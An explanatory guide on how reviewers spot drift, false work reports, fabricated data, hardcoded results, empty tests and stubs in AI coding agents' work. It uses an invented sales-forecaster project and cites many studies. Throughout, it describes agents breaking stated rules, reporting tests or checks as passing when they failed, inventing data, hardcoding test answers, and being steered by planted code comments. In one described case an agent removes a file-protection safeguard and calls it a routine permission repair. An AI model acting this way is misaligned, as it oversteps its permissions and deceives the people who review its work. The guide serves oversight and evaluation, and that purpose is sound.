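# Criteria for detecting drift, fabricated data and stub implementations in an AI coding agent's work

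## What does a reviewer have to go on, and what counts as a fault?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. A person describes the task, and the agent works on it for minutes or hours, then returns the changed code and a message about what it did. A reviewer then decides whether to accept the work. The reviewer may be the person who set the task, a colleague, or another program, often a second language model (an LLM judge). Reviewers look for bugs, as they would in any software, but also for departures from instructions, invented numbers, and code or tests that look finished but don't do what they are supposed to do.

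### How a coding agent works through a task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of tools the model may call, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a final message for the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same cycle. To fix failing tests, for example, the agent might run them, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit those files and run the tests again.

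A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the surrounding program replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A coding agent may therefore follow a rule for the first hour and break it in the third, even though nobody has withdrawn it. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a context file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which holds a project's standing instructions to agents.

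### Why reviewers rarely read every line

Reviewers usually have too much code to read. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests (sets of code changes that await approval) roughly tripled, while the pool of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

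In a survey at a large multinational software company, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found that 71% of respondents had shifted their attention toward design and intent when reviewing, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said they felt they had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have made changes elsewhere too.

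Developers differ in how much of an agent's code they read. Among the practitioners in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one still reviews every line and another admits that he does not read most of the code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review faster than people can. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which gives this view some support. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a defect, so this measure misses unnoticed defects. Agents that take over reviewing also still need criteria to apply.

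### An invented project: the sales forecaster

This section introduces an invented project that will serve as a recurring example. A shop owner asks a coding agent to build a sales forecaster. The program must read the sales files the owner supplies, predict each product's sales for the coming weeks, and report its accuracy as the average percentage by which its forecasts miss real sales in weeks it did not learn from. It must also serve the forecasts over an API, an interface that other programs use to request data.

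The project's AGENTS.md file lists three stated principles, meaning explicit rules that the agent has to follow:

- Use only the supplied data.
- Store everything in SQLite, a database engine that keeps a whole database in a single file.
- Leave the acceptance tests unchanged. (The owner wrote these tests to decide whether to accept the work.)

### Five kinds of evidence

A reviewer of the forecaster can examine the request with its principles, the code changes, the tests, the transcript and the work report.

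The reviewer judges the rest of the material against the request, which comprises the owner's message, the context file, and any system prompt (standing instructions from whoever operates the agent). A reviewer who reads only the message will miss rules, and may also be puzzled by rules the owner never wrote. Claude Code, for example, adds its own instructions about attribution lines in commits. A request can also have gaps. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. They traced 15% of these episodes to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. One developer, for example, asked for pagination and meant page-by-page navigation, but the agent built a list that loads endlessly as the user scrolls. Similarly, the forecaster's principles do not mention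 software libraries, so an agent that installs one to fit its forecasts breaks none of them, even if the owner would have preferred that it didn't.

The reviewer usually sees the code changes as a diff, a listing of the lines that the agent added and removed. It shows whether the agent edited the acceptance tests or connected the program to a different database. A diff omits everything the agent did without changing code. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the resulting code. A diff also omits the old code around the change, which may cancel the change's effect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user that a new search would bring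 up all the findings. The agent had made the edit, but the existing screens still sent the service a limit of 100.

Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with an expected answer. A pass shows that the code gave the expected answer for those inputs, under those conditions. It shows less if the test replaces a real component with a mock, a stand-in such as an imitation database. A pass also shows nothing about what the test doesn't cover. In another case from Yang and colleagues, 225 tests passed and the agent reported that it was done, but it had sent the finished change to the wrong repository. In practice, reviewers still rely heavily on tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) argues that once agents write more code than anyone can read, oversight is reduced to the test suite. For that reason, it also uses held-out tests, which the agent never sees while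 it works.

The transcript records the agent's messages, commands and command outputs, so a reviewer can see what the agent ran, in what order, and what came back. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. Such records are incomplete. Codex stores the model's reasoning in the conversation as a short summary and an encrypted block that the reviewer cannot read. When an agent hands part of a task to a subagent, a helper with its own conversation, only a summary comes back to the main one. The agent's commands also determine how much output is recorded. Yang and colleagues report a case in which the agent filtered a code checker's output down to its summary line and announced "All clean"; a later check found a formatting error. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed log or audit agent actions.

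The work report is the agent's own account of what it did and what state the work is in. Reviewers often read it first, and sometimes read nothing else. It gives them a list of claims to check and is the natural place for the agent to disclose unfinished work, but it is weak evidence that its claims are true. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

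Most findings come from comparing two kinds of evidence. If the forecaster's work report gives an average error of 8%, the reviewer looks in the transcript for the command that printed the number, then in the code for the calculation behind it. If no command printed it, the claim lacks support, but the reviewer needs a fresh run to find out whether the number is also wrong.

### Faults and honest failures

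Software can fail even when no one has misrepresented it or broken a rule. The table defines six faults and pairs each with an honest failure or a legitimate piece of work that resembles it.

| Fault | Meaning | Example in the forecaster | Honest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | A departure from a stated principle that nobody authorised, often growing over a long task | The agent downloads a table of public holidays to improve its forecasts | The agent finds the supplied data too thin, stops, and asks whether it may use another source |
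| False work report | A claim about the work that the records contradict or do not support | "All acceptance tests pass", after a last run with two failures | "Two acceptance tests still fail and I have not found the cause" |
| Fabricated data | Data or measurements that the agent invented and presents as observed or computed | The agent cannot read the file for March and fills the month with plausible sales figures | The agent leaves March out and reports the gap |
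| Hardcoded result | An answer written into the code for particular inputs, in place of the computation that should produce it | The API returns stored numbers for the three products that appear in the acceptance tests | A documented default of zero for products with no sales history |
| Empty test | A test that passes whether or not the code works | A test of accuracy checks only that the program prints a percentage | A narrow test that the agent describes as narrow |
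| Stub | A placeholder with the right name and interface but without the required behaviour | The function that should save forecasts returns "success" and writes nothing to SQLite | The same function stops with a "not implemented" error, and the work report lists it as unfinished |

For false reports, fabricated data and stubs, what counts as a fault depends mostly on whether the agent discloses what it has and hasn't done. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) illustrates this with an agent whose download tool does not work. An honest agent reports that the download failed, so the user knows the file is missing. A deceptive one invents the file's contents, saves them under the expected name and reports success.

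Drift is different because it depends on whether the agent had permission. If the agent moves the forecaster's data to PostgreSQL, a larger database system, and says so accurately in its work report, the move is still drift, since only the shop owner could lift the SQLite rule. Reporting the move does make the damage easier to undo.

A single act can contain more than one fault. In the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, 38% involved a broken developer constraint, 23% an inaccurate report by the agent on its own work, and 18% faulty code. More than a quarter of the inaccurate reports also involved a broken constraint, typically because the agent claimed to have met a condition that it had not. Broken constraints and faulty code appeared in the same session less often than chance would predict, so a reviewer who finds the code sound has learned little about whether the agent kept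 to its rules. The percentages cover only problems that a developer noticed and objected to in writing, so they may omit convincing stubs and plausible false numbers.

Model developers track some of the same behaviour. Anthropic reports in its Mythos 5.1 system card that the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints, hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed tasks. Tang and colleagues likewise found that the rate of trouble per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports each made up a larger share of the trouble that remained.

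None of the six definitions requires proof of intent, so a reviewer identifies a fault from the work and its records. Intent may still affect the response to the fault. Requiring a motive first would be impractical because Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 27% of all episodes and 48% of the inaccurate reports.

### Reward hacking, and how to measure a reviewer

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure, such as a test suite, without doing what the measure was meant to check. Hardcoding results is a clear example. Zhao and colleagues asked an agent to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and it produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs instead. They measure reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests. If the forecaster passes 50 of 50 visible tests (100%)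 and 35 of 50 held-out tests (70%), the gap is 30 percentage points. In their experiments, the gap widened as programs grew. This measure can slightly overstate reward hacking, because an agent that honestly overlooked how two features interact would also produce a gap.

Reviewers also make errors, which can be measured by precision, recall and the false-alarm rate. Suppose agents deliver 100 pieces of work, of which 20 contain a fault. A reviewer flags 25 pieces, and 15 of these are faulty. Precision is the share of flagged pieces that are faulty, which is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of faulty pieces that the reviewer flagged, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The other 10 flags are false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound pieces that the reviewer flagged, which is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

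Precision depends on how common faults are. Suppose the same reviewer, working just as carefully, checks 100 pieces from a better agent, and only 4 are faulty. The reviewer catches 3 of them and raises 12 false alarms among the other 96. Only 3 of the 15 flagged pieces are faulty, so precision drops to 20%.

Yang and colleagues measured how well LLM judges check work reports against the transcript, using the researchers' own annotations as the standard. Given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, GPT-6 Astra reached 79% precision and 60% recall. FaithDetector, a procedure that directs the same model to check observations, evidence, completion and technical explanations, reached 91% precision and 87% recall. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's statement that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed.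 The file had been absent before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file.

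## When has an agent departed from a stated principle?

In Tang and colleagues' study, the developers who complained of broken constraints already knew which rule they cared about. A later reviewer has to find the rule, decide what it covers, and then identify an action by the agent that broke it.

Many rules in context files are hard to check from the resulting files alone. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 14,902 candidate instructions from the context files of public software projects. They kept an instruction only if the file stated it outright, an agent could act on it, and the resulting files would show whether the agent had done so. Fewer than half (6,552) passed, and a manual check of a sample suggested that even this count was too high. "Run the linter" failed, for example, because running a linter (a program that checks code for style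 errors and likely bugs) leaves no mark on the files. A reviewer with the transcript can still look for the command there.

### Turning a principle into a check

The example here is the forecaster's rule "Store everything in SQLite", but the steps apply to any principle.

1. Quote the principle word for word and note where it stands. A paraphrase can change the rule. "Use SQLite" would permit a second store next to the database, and "Store everything in SQLite" does not. Context files also change, so the reviewer needs the version that was in force while the agent worked.

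2. Establish its scope and priority. Headings often limit a rule. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, gives the example of "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing", which covers backend tests and nothing else. Priority settles which instruction wins in a conflict. Models learn in training to rank system and user messages above text that tools return, as Xu and Wu explain in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026). AGENTS.md reaches the model as an instruction, while the project's code reaches it as tool output. A comment in the forecaster's code that recommends CSV files therefore has no authority over the SQLite rule, but a later message from the owner does. The reviewer should also decide at this point what "everything" includes. Sales records and forecasts clearly belong, while log files are doubtful.

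3. Name the observable act that would break it. Here the act is writing sales records or forecasts anywhere other than the SQLite file. Its traces include a driver for another database, a connection address, or a call that writes CSV or JSON. The check should be no stricter than the rule. Voria and colleagues had a language model write a checking script for each instruction, and when they inspected 94 of the accepted scripts, 27 did not match the instruction. The most common error was to treat an example in the context file as a requirement.

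4. Look for the act in the code and the transcript. The reviewer searches the diff for the traces, then runs the program and sees which files change. The transcript may contain commands that leave nothing in the diff, such as one that copies the data into another database by hand. The result can be "kept", "broken" or "no evidence". Of the 4,123 scripts that Voria and colleagues accepted, 62% reported compliance even for a commit with no relevant files. A change to the forecaster's README neither keeps nor breaks the SQLite rule.

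5. Look for later permission. It has to come from someone with the authority to give it, before the act, and it has to cover the act. "Make the database faster" does not lift the SQLite rule. Nor does the owner's silence after the agent announces a move to PostgreSQL. Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, proposes a system in which agents may suggest changes to a project's basic constraints, but only a human architect may approve them or grant an exception. On that view, an agent that edits AGENTS.md to allow PostgreSQL has not given itself permission.

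This check will flag some code that follows the principle. The owner may have asked for a CSV export of the forecasts, for instance, or a library may write its own temporary files. In both cases the reviewer should find out whether the program keeps its own data in the other file or only produces a copy.

### Rules that need judgment

Suppose the owner had added a fourth line to AGENTS.md: "Keep it simple." The reviewer can quote it and settle its scope, but it's hard to name an act that would break it. The reviewer could set a limit on something countable, such as new libraries or lines of code. But the owner never set one, so an agent that exceeded it would have broken the reviewer's rule, not the owner's.

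A better approach is to ask the reviewer to compare the agent's code with a shorter program that would meet the same request. For example, if the owner wanted one forecasting method and the agent built a plug-in system for swapping methods, the reviewer can point to the extra layer and describe a program without it. If the reviewer can't describe a shorter program, the complaint is probably a matter of taste. Even a good comparison is a stronger reason to ask the owner about the extra code than to conclude that the agent drifted, since the owner may have wanted to add methods later.

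Sharma's tool, ContextCov, makes a similar distinction. It turns a context file's rules on forbidden commands, code patterns and dependencies between modules into executable checks that run automatically while the agent works. Some rules depend on what the code is for, such as a rule in Microsoft's VS Code project against using another component's storage keys. For these, ContextCov uses an LLM judge and issues only a warning.

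Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. An agent that had the rules only in its prompt finished 67.0% of the tasks without a violation. With ContextCov's checks and up to five rounds of feedback, it finished 88.3% without a violation and fixed slightly more bugs (57.3% against 53.0%). The compliance gain is partly built in, because the same checks were used for feedback and scoring. People reviewed 384 of the violations that the checks had flagged in existing code and agreed with 82.8% of them. The projects had no context files, so a language model wrote them from existing documentation.

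A third agent, which received feedback from an LLM critic, scored 50.3%, but that number looks unreliable. The executable checks and the critic's own assessment should be separate measurements, yet for this agent the paper lists the same count of clean results, 151 of 300, and the same average number of violations under both.

ContextCov reads ambiguous rules strictly. Given the rule "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing JavaScript packages), it blocks three rival tools throughout the project. Sharma accepts the resulting false alarms because a developer can override them or rewrite the rule. Strictness makes more sense for a tool that interrupts an agent than for a reviewer who assigns fault afterwards. Suppose the forecaster's agent installs a library that happens to include a calendar of public holidays. This violates "Use only the supplied data" on a strict reading, but not on a looser one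 that treats the calendar as part of the software. The reviewer should give the owner both readings and ask which one they meant.

### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied how agents depart from a stated goal over a long task. They gave language models a simulated stock portfolio to manage and a goal in the system prompt, such as minimising carbon emissions. The models then received news items and emails containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to change course. All four models drifted to some extent, although the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, held to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (units of text of roughly a word or less).

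Arike and colleagues scored drift through action, such as buying the wrong stocks, separately from drift through inaction, such as failing to sell stocks that no longer fitted the goal. Code reviewers need to look for both. A diff shows an agent's forbidden additions, but reviewers will notice that it left out a required step only if they check for that step.

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the trading experiment and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. They then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and asked them to continue for ten more steps. Several kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In one variant, most of the models recognised the correct goal and spent new money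 accordingly, but kept the unsuitable stocks GPT-4o-mini had bought.

Unclear instructions explained part of this. GPT-5 mini complied imperfectly at first, but consistently once Menon and colleagues specified that the agent had to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held. The effect of an inherited history also varied a lot between the trading simulation and a second one set in an emergency room, so it may differ again in coding.

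But coding agents often take over unfinished work. Suppose an earlier session made the forecaster save its predictions to a CSV file, and a new agent then builds an API that reads from it. The new agent's diff contains no code that writes CSV, so a reviewer who looks only at that diff would miss the departure. The reviewer needs to check the whole program, then use the history to find out who introduced the problem.

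In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested drift directly in code. They ran three small models (GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1) in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. An AGENTS.md file held one constraint, which OpenCode placed in the system prompt. In each run, the agent received 12 requests in random order, each to add a function to a file. After each request, the researchers recorded whether the new code kept to the constraint. They ran every condition ten times.

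The constraints set one value against another:

| Values in conflict | Instruction that favoured the first value | Text the researchers searched for |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and privacy | Send raw user records to the data pipeline | `anonymize=False` or `anonymize=True` |
| Convenience and security | Write the supplied service passwords into the source code | Any of the supplied passwords |
| Efficiency and security | Rely on a stored login and skip the repeat check of the user's token | `auth_client.validate_token(` |

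Each pair also had a version with the opposite instruction, and both versions ran with and without pressure. The pressure came from comments in the code that argued against the constraint. Some were mild, such as a tip from a fellow developer, while others were written as compliance notices that warned of large fines.

When the instruction favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate climbed during the run and reached 100% by the ninth request. When told to send raw records, the same model never violated the instruction without the comments but almost always did with them. Haiku 4.5 also moved towards privacy under pressure, but rarely broke a constraint without that pressure. Neither model moved much in the opposite direction, but Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes sent raw records when it was told to anonymise them and saw comments about lost accuracy.

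The study counted more secure code as a departure when it went against an instruction, because it measured whether agents followed their instructions. The person who runs a project may have good reasons for an instruction that looks careless. The instruction to send raw records, for example, cited an authorised data-processing agreement. The agents could also have refused openly. Saebo and colleagues left refusals out of the count, so the violations come from agents that went ahead and wrote something else. This behaviour is also a security risk, because anyone who can add a comment to the code could invent a security concern to steer the agent away from its instructions. A reviewer who thinks the rule is a bad one can record the departure and tell the owner about both the departure and the problem with the rule.

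The researchers relied on text search because each constraint left the agent with two options that were easy to tell apart in the code. They also asked an LLM judge to identify deliberate violations, but its ability to spot them varied. This task was harder because the judge had to find evidence of a plan as well as a violation. The two methods agreed closely on GPT-5 mini's move towards security. When there was no pressure, text search found a rising number of violations of the password instruction, but the judge found no plan behind them, so the models may simply have failed to carry out the instruction. Text search can also make mistakes. For example, a search for the original token check call would miss a check made through a helper function.

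These violation rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would drift in ordinary work. The models and codebases were small, and the researchers designed somewhat contrived constraints to force a choice between two options. All of the conflicts involved security or privacy, so a conflict between, say, speed and readability might turn out differently. The timing matters most for reviewers, because GPT-5 mini followed the efficiency rule at first, and someone who checked only the earliest requests would have passed it.

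### Compliance in real repositories

Voria and colleagues ran their scripts on 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 repositories. They could evaluate the 2,053 instructions that had an accepted script and at least one relevant commit. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits. They followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and the remaining 8.3% only some of the time.

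Small samples explain part of the split between high and low compliance rates. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and about a quarter had just one, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% fell at one of the extremes. Errors in the scripts also affected the rates. Some scripts were too strict, such as those that treated an example as a requirement, and others reported compliance by default. If agents seem to break a rule every time, a reviewer should make sure that the check works and that the rule still fits the project before concluding that agents ignore it.

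The wording of a rule also affects compliance. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested four wordings of one rule in the context files for 86 tasks. The rule required the agent to place a marker comment in every Python function it added or changed. Claude Opus 5 complied in 78% of sessions when the rule was a direct order and in 64% when it began with "If you add or modify a Python function". Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 72% for the direct order to 17% for a version that began with "Never". A session counted as a failure if even one function was unmarked, which lowers all of these figures. The four versions impose the same duty, so awkward wording does not excuse a violation, but an owner whose agents keep breaking a rule could try stating it more directly.

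Agents are worst at following rules that forbid them to do something. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents 106 issues to fix in 49 open-source repositories with rules about AI contributions. Some of these projects ban AI contributions, and others reserve certain steps for a person. On their own, the agents never followed either kind of rule. Other projects require contributors to disclose their use of AI or to run certain tests, and the agents followed those rules between 4% and 92% of the time, depending on the rule and the agent.

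The agents opened the file with the relevant policy in only 12 of 347 runs, excluding runs in which they received it automatically. A stated principle is one that the agent was given, so an agent that breaks a project policy it never saw hasn't drifted from its instructions.

Yang, He and Zhou also tested the agents with the ban quoted in AGENTS.md. Three of the four still never declined, and GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs, so not knowing about the ban was not the main obstacle. When the researchers named the violated clause after the agent had submitted its work and asked it to fix the submission, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. The same kind of feedback about missing tests brought compliance to at least 90% for every agent, which suggests that agents are far more willing to add a step than to give up finished work.

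These results call for caution because only nine or ten valid runs per agent tested the rules about handing a step to a person, and zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate as high as a third. The agents also never submitted anything to a real project. The researchers counted a finished change with a filled-in description as a submission, although an agent could argue that a ban on contributions does not cover a local copy. However, they did not give agents credit just for producing no contribution. GPT-5.3-Codex produced none in 19 runs, but it earned no credit for them because it had failed to solve the task each time and never mentioned the policy.

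The forecaster's rule to leave the acceptance tests unchanged also requires restraint. The owner can check whether the agent followed it by comparing the test files with a copy saved before the work began. Yang, He and Zhou recommend that projects enforce such rules from outside the agent, which the owner could do by keeping the acceptance tests where the agent cannot write to them.

### Stale and conflicting principles

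A context file can become outdated when the code changes. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which Treude and Baltes ran an automatic checker on 356 repositories and found references to outdated code in the context files of 23% of them.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026), one instruction file gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the agents often filtered its output in a way that made the shell report success. They usually recovered within a few steps and fixed the bug. The study covered three such files, and no agent corrected the outdated line. An agent that runs an outdated command has followed its instructions, so this isn't drift. The reviewer should still check that the agent eventually ran some tests, and should tell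 the owner that the file is outdated.

An outdated line can also lead to worse code. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the context file prescribed one convention and the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might prescribe `print` where the code used a logging library. Claude Code and Codex CLI followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

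Xu and Wu distinguish rules for the agent from descriptions of the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and code that violates it does not make it false. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, which the agent can compare with the code. If a description is wrong, an agent that follows the code and reports the mismatch has only ignored a mistake. A line like "Use print() for progress messages" could be either, so the agent has to ask, or make the smallest change it can and say which reading it chose. Rewriting old modules that were not part of the request goes well beyond the smallest change.

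The researchers also added a sentence to the user's instructions that gave existing code priority over documentation and asked the agent to report any conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped. For a reviewer, such a sentence counts as permission to depart from the context file. However, the experiment did not cover the risk of following code that is wrong, because the context file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If an earlier session had already broken the forecaster's SQLite rule, an instruction to follow the existing code would direct the next agent to keep breaking it.

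Two current rules can also conflict. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran into such a conflict by accident. His rules file told agents to implement exactly what each task asked. It also told them to require an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request, for any operation a client might retry. Three agents stuck to the tasks. Codex CLI required the key where the tasks had not mentioned it. The hidden tests never sent a key, so its score on them fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it.

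Codex CLI's code did not do what the tests expected because the instructions conflicted, so calling the failure drift would be a false alarm. The file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of any ambiguous requirement, and Dhuri accepts that the agent's reading was defensible. A reviewer who had only the test scores would miss this and conclude that the agent had done something wrong.

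An agent's response to a conflict should depend on how hard its choice would be to undo. Grabowski's proposal lets agents make internal, reversible changes on their own, but requires human approval before anyone merges a change to a basic constraint. By that standard, an agent can settle a conflict over message formatting and mention it in the work report, but it should ask before moving a database.

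Suppose the shop owner asks for forecasts that allow for public holidays, but the supplied files contain no holiday dates. The request conflicts with the instruction "Use only the supplied data". The agent should quote both instructions to the owner and offer options, such as the owner supplying a holiday list or permitting the agent to download one. Meanwhile, it should continue with the parts of the forecaster that don't depend on the answer. If the agent downloads a calendar, the reviewer should ask the owner whether the request was meant to allow that. If the agent didn't disclose the download, the reviewer should also report that it hid a choice that only the owner could make.

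## How can a departure be told from a legitimate design investigation?

An agent that doubts whether SQLite suits the forecaster has to study the alternatives before it can advise the shop owner well. It might read the PostgreSQL documentation, compare how the two databases handle simultaneous writes, and fill pages of the transcript with what it learns. A reviewer who searches that transcript for "PostgreSQL" will find dozens of matches, even if the agent has followed every rule.

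### What a principle restricts

A principle usually restricts what an agent builds or does, and leaves it free to consider anything. "Store everything in SQLite" is a rule about where data goes, so an agent that studies PostgreSQL and then saves the forecasts in SQLite has followed it. Banning the study of alternatives would also hurt the owner, who needs to know when a rule no longer suits the project.

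Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Overeager Coding Agents*, which studies agents that do more than a harmless request called for, such as deleting a file the user never mentioned. An action counts as overeager only if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. Mentioning a forbidden action without carrying it out does not count as overeager.

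Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, label the files for each task as editable, inspect-only, required or protected. An agent can read an inspect-only file to understand the task but must not change it. In a pilot with 40 maintenance tasks at one company, an agent with these labels made 22 unnecessary edits, against 56 without them, and produced 18 acceptable patches instead of 9. The labels also helped the agent find the right files, so the pilot doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating reading from editing. Each task ran only once per condition, and the researchers judged the patches without running the project's full test suite.

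Some rules restrict the investigation itself. An agent told "Do not open the customer records" breaks that rule as soon as it opens them. If the shop owner had written "Don't spend time on other databases", a long comparison of databases would be a departure even if the agent then kept SQLite.

### Did the work change, or only the discussion?

The reviewer can start with the delivered work, because that is what the SQLite rule restricts. If the finished program keeps all its data in SQLite, the discussion of PostgreSQL did not break the rule. But the reviewer should also look for lasting effects outside the code, such as sales records that the agent copied to a PostgreSQL server for a comparison and left there.

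Agents sometimes change files when the user only wants to discuss the code. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions at natural points and had a language model play the user and the computer from there. In one scenario, the user asked only questions, such as why some code was slow or how feasible a feature would be. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one run, the user asked DeepSeek how feasible a feature would be, and it built the feature.

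These counts include trivial edits. A person checked ten of the sessions and disagreed with the LLM judge on three. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Lim and Neo kept the strict count because their written definition covered every file.

An agent can also mistake a question for a request in real work. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked why one slide was in landscape format. The agent changed the format, and the developer then explained that the whole presentation should be in landscape. If the shop owner asks "Would PostgreSQL be better?", the agent may investigate but doesn't have permission to switch.

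### Where did the question come from, and how did the agent test it?

A design question is easier to justify when it arises from a requirement. The forecaster must serve forecasts to other programs, and SQLite allows only one write at a time, so an agent has reason to ask whether SQLite can handle the load. An agent that looks into PostgreSQL because "serious projects use it" has a weaker reason. But this criterion can mislead. An agent can start from a real requirement and then switch databases without permission, and an idle question does little damage if the agent drops it after two minutes.

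The reviewer can also check whether the agent gathered evidence that could have changed its conclusion. For example, the agent could measure how many requests per second the SQLite version handles and compare that with the traffic the shop expects. If it only lists PostgreSQL's advantages, without trying to find out whether the shop needs them, it may have already decided to switch. An experiment isn't always necessary, because the documentation sometimes states a limit that plainly rules an option out. Even if a careful test shows that PostgreSQL is twice as fast, the agent still needs permission to depart from the SQLite rule.

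Any experiments should be isolated and reversible. Code experiments usually belong on a separate branch, a parallel version that the owner can discard without affecting the main one. Data experiments belong in a temporary database with invented test records, clearly labelled as invented. The reviewer can compare the main branch before and after the trial and check that the agent removed the temporary database. Isolation protects the owner from a failed trial, but a change that is easy to undo can still be a departure. An agent that delivers the PostgreSQL version as finished work has broken the rule, even if one command could restore the old database code.

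### Did the owner know, and did the owner decide?

An owner can object to a departure only if they know about it. Useful disclosure names the rule and the action that conflicts with it, because an agent can describe every step and still obscure what it is doing. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Terra had to edit a file the system had marked read-only. It tried to restore write permission, but the system refused. Terra then found a second protection that marked the file unchangeable, removed it, and made the edit. In the transcript, it described these steps as routine permission repairs and never told the user that it had removed a safeguard.

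If the work conflicts with a rule, whoever has the authority to change the rule should decide what to do. Eun and colleagues list three ways to handle an agent that finds its limits too narrow. The system could forbid the agent to cross them, let it request an extension from a person or another agent, or let it extend them itself and record why. They leave the choice open. For a principle that the owner has stated outright, a request is the safest option, since a record written afterwards gives the owner no chance to refuse.

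An agent can make some design choices without asking the owner. If the instruction in AGENTS.md had been to use "any lightweight database", the agent could have compared several and picked one. Asking the owner about every library and file name would also take up the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Did the investigation end in a decision?

A design investigation is meant to reach a decision, so the transcript should contain an outcome. The agent might keep SQLite, ask the owner to change the rule, or conclude that the evidence is too thin and keep SQLite for now. If it goes back and forth between databases without reaching an outcome, the reviewer should check which one the code ended up using. An unfinished investigation isn't proof of drift, however, since the session may have ended too soon. Reaching a decision also doesn't make the investigation legitimate, because an agent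 that silently switches databases has made a decision too.

### Which criteria settle the matter?

Two of these criteria decide whether the agent drifted: whether its work or actions broke the rule, and whether someone with the authority to lift the rule had done so beforehand. Breaking the rule without permission is drift even if the agent had a good question, careful measurements and a tidy branch. An investigation can look strange without being drift, as long as nothing the agent did broke the rule.

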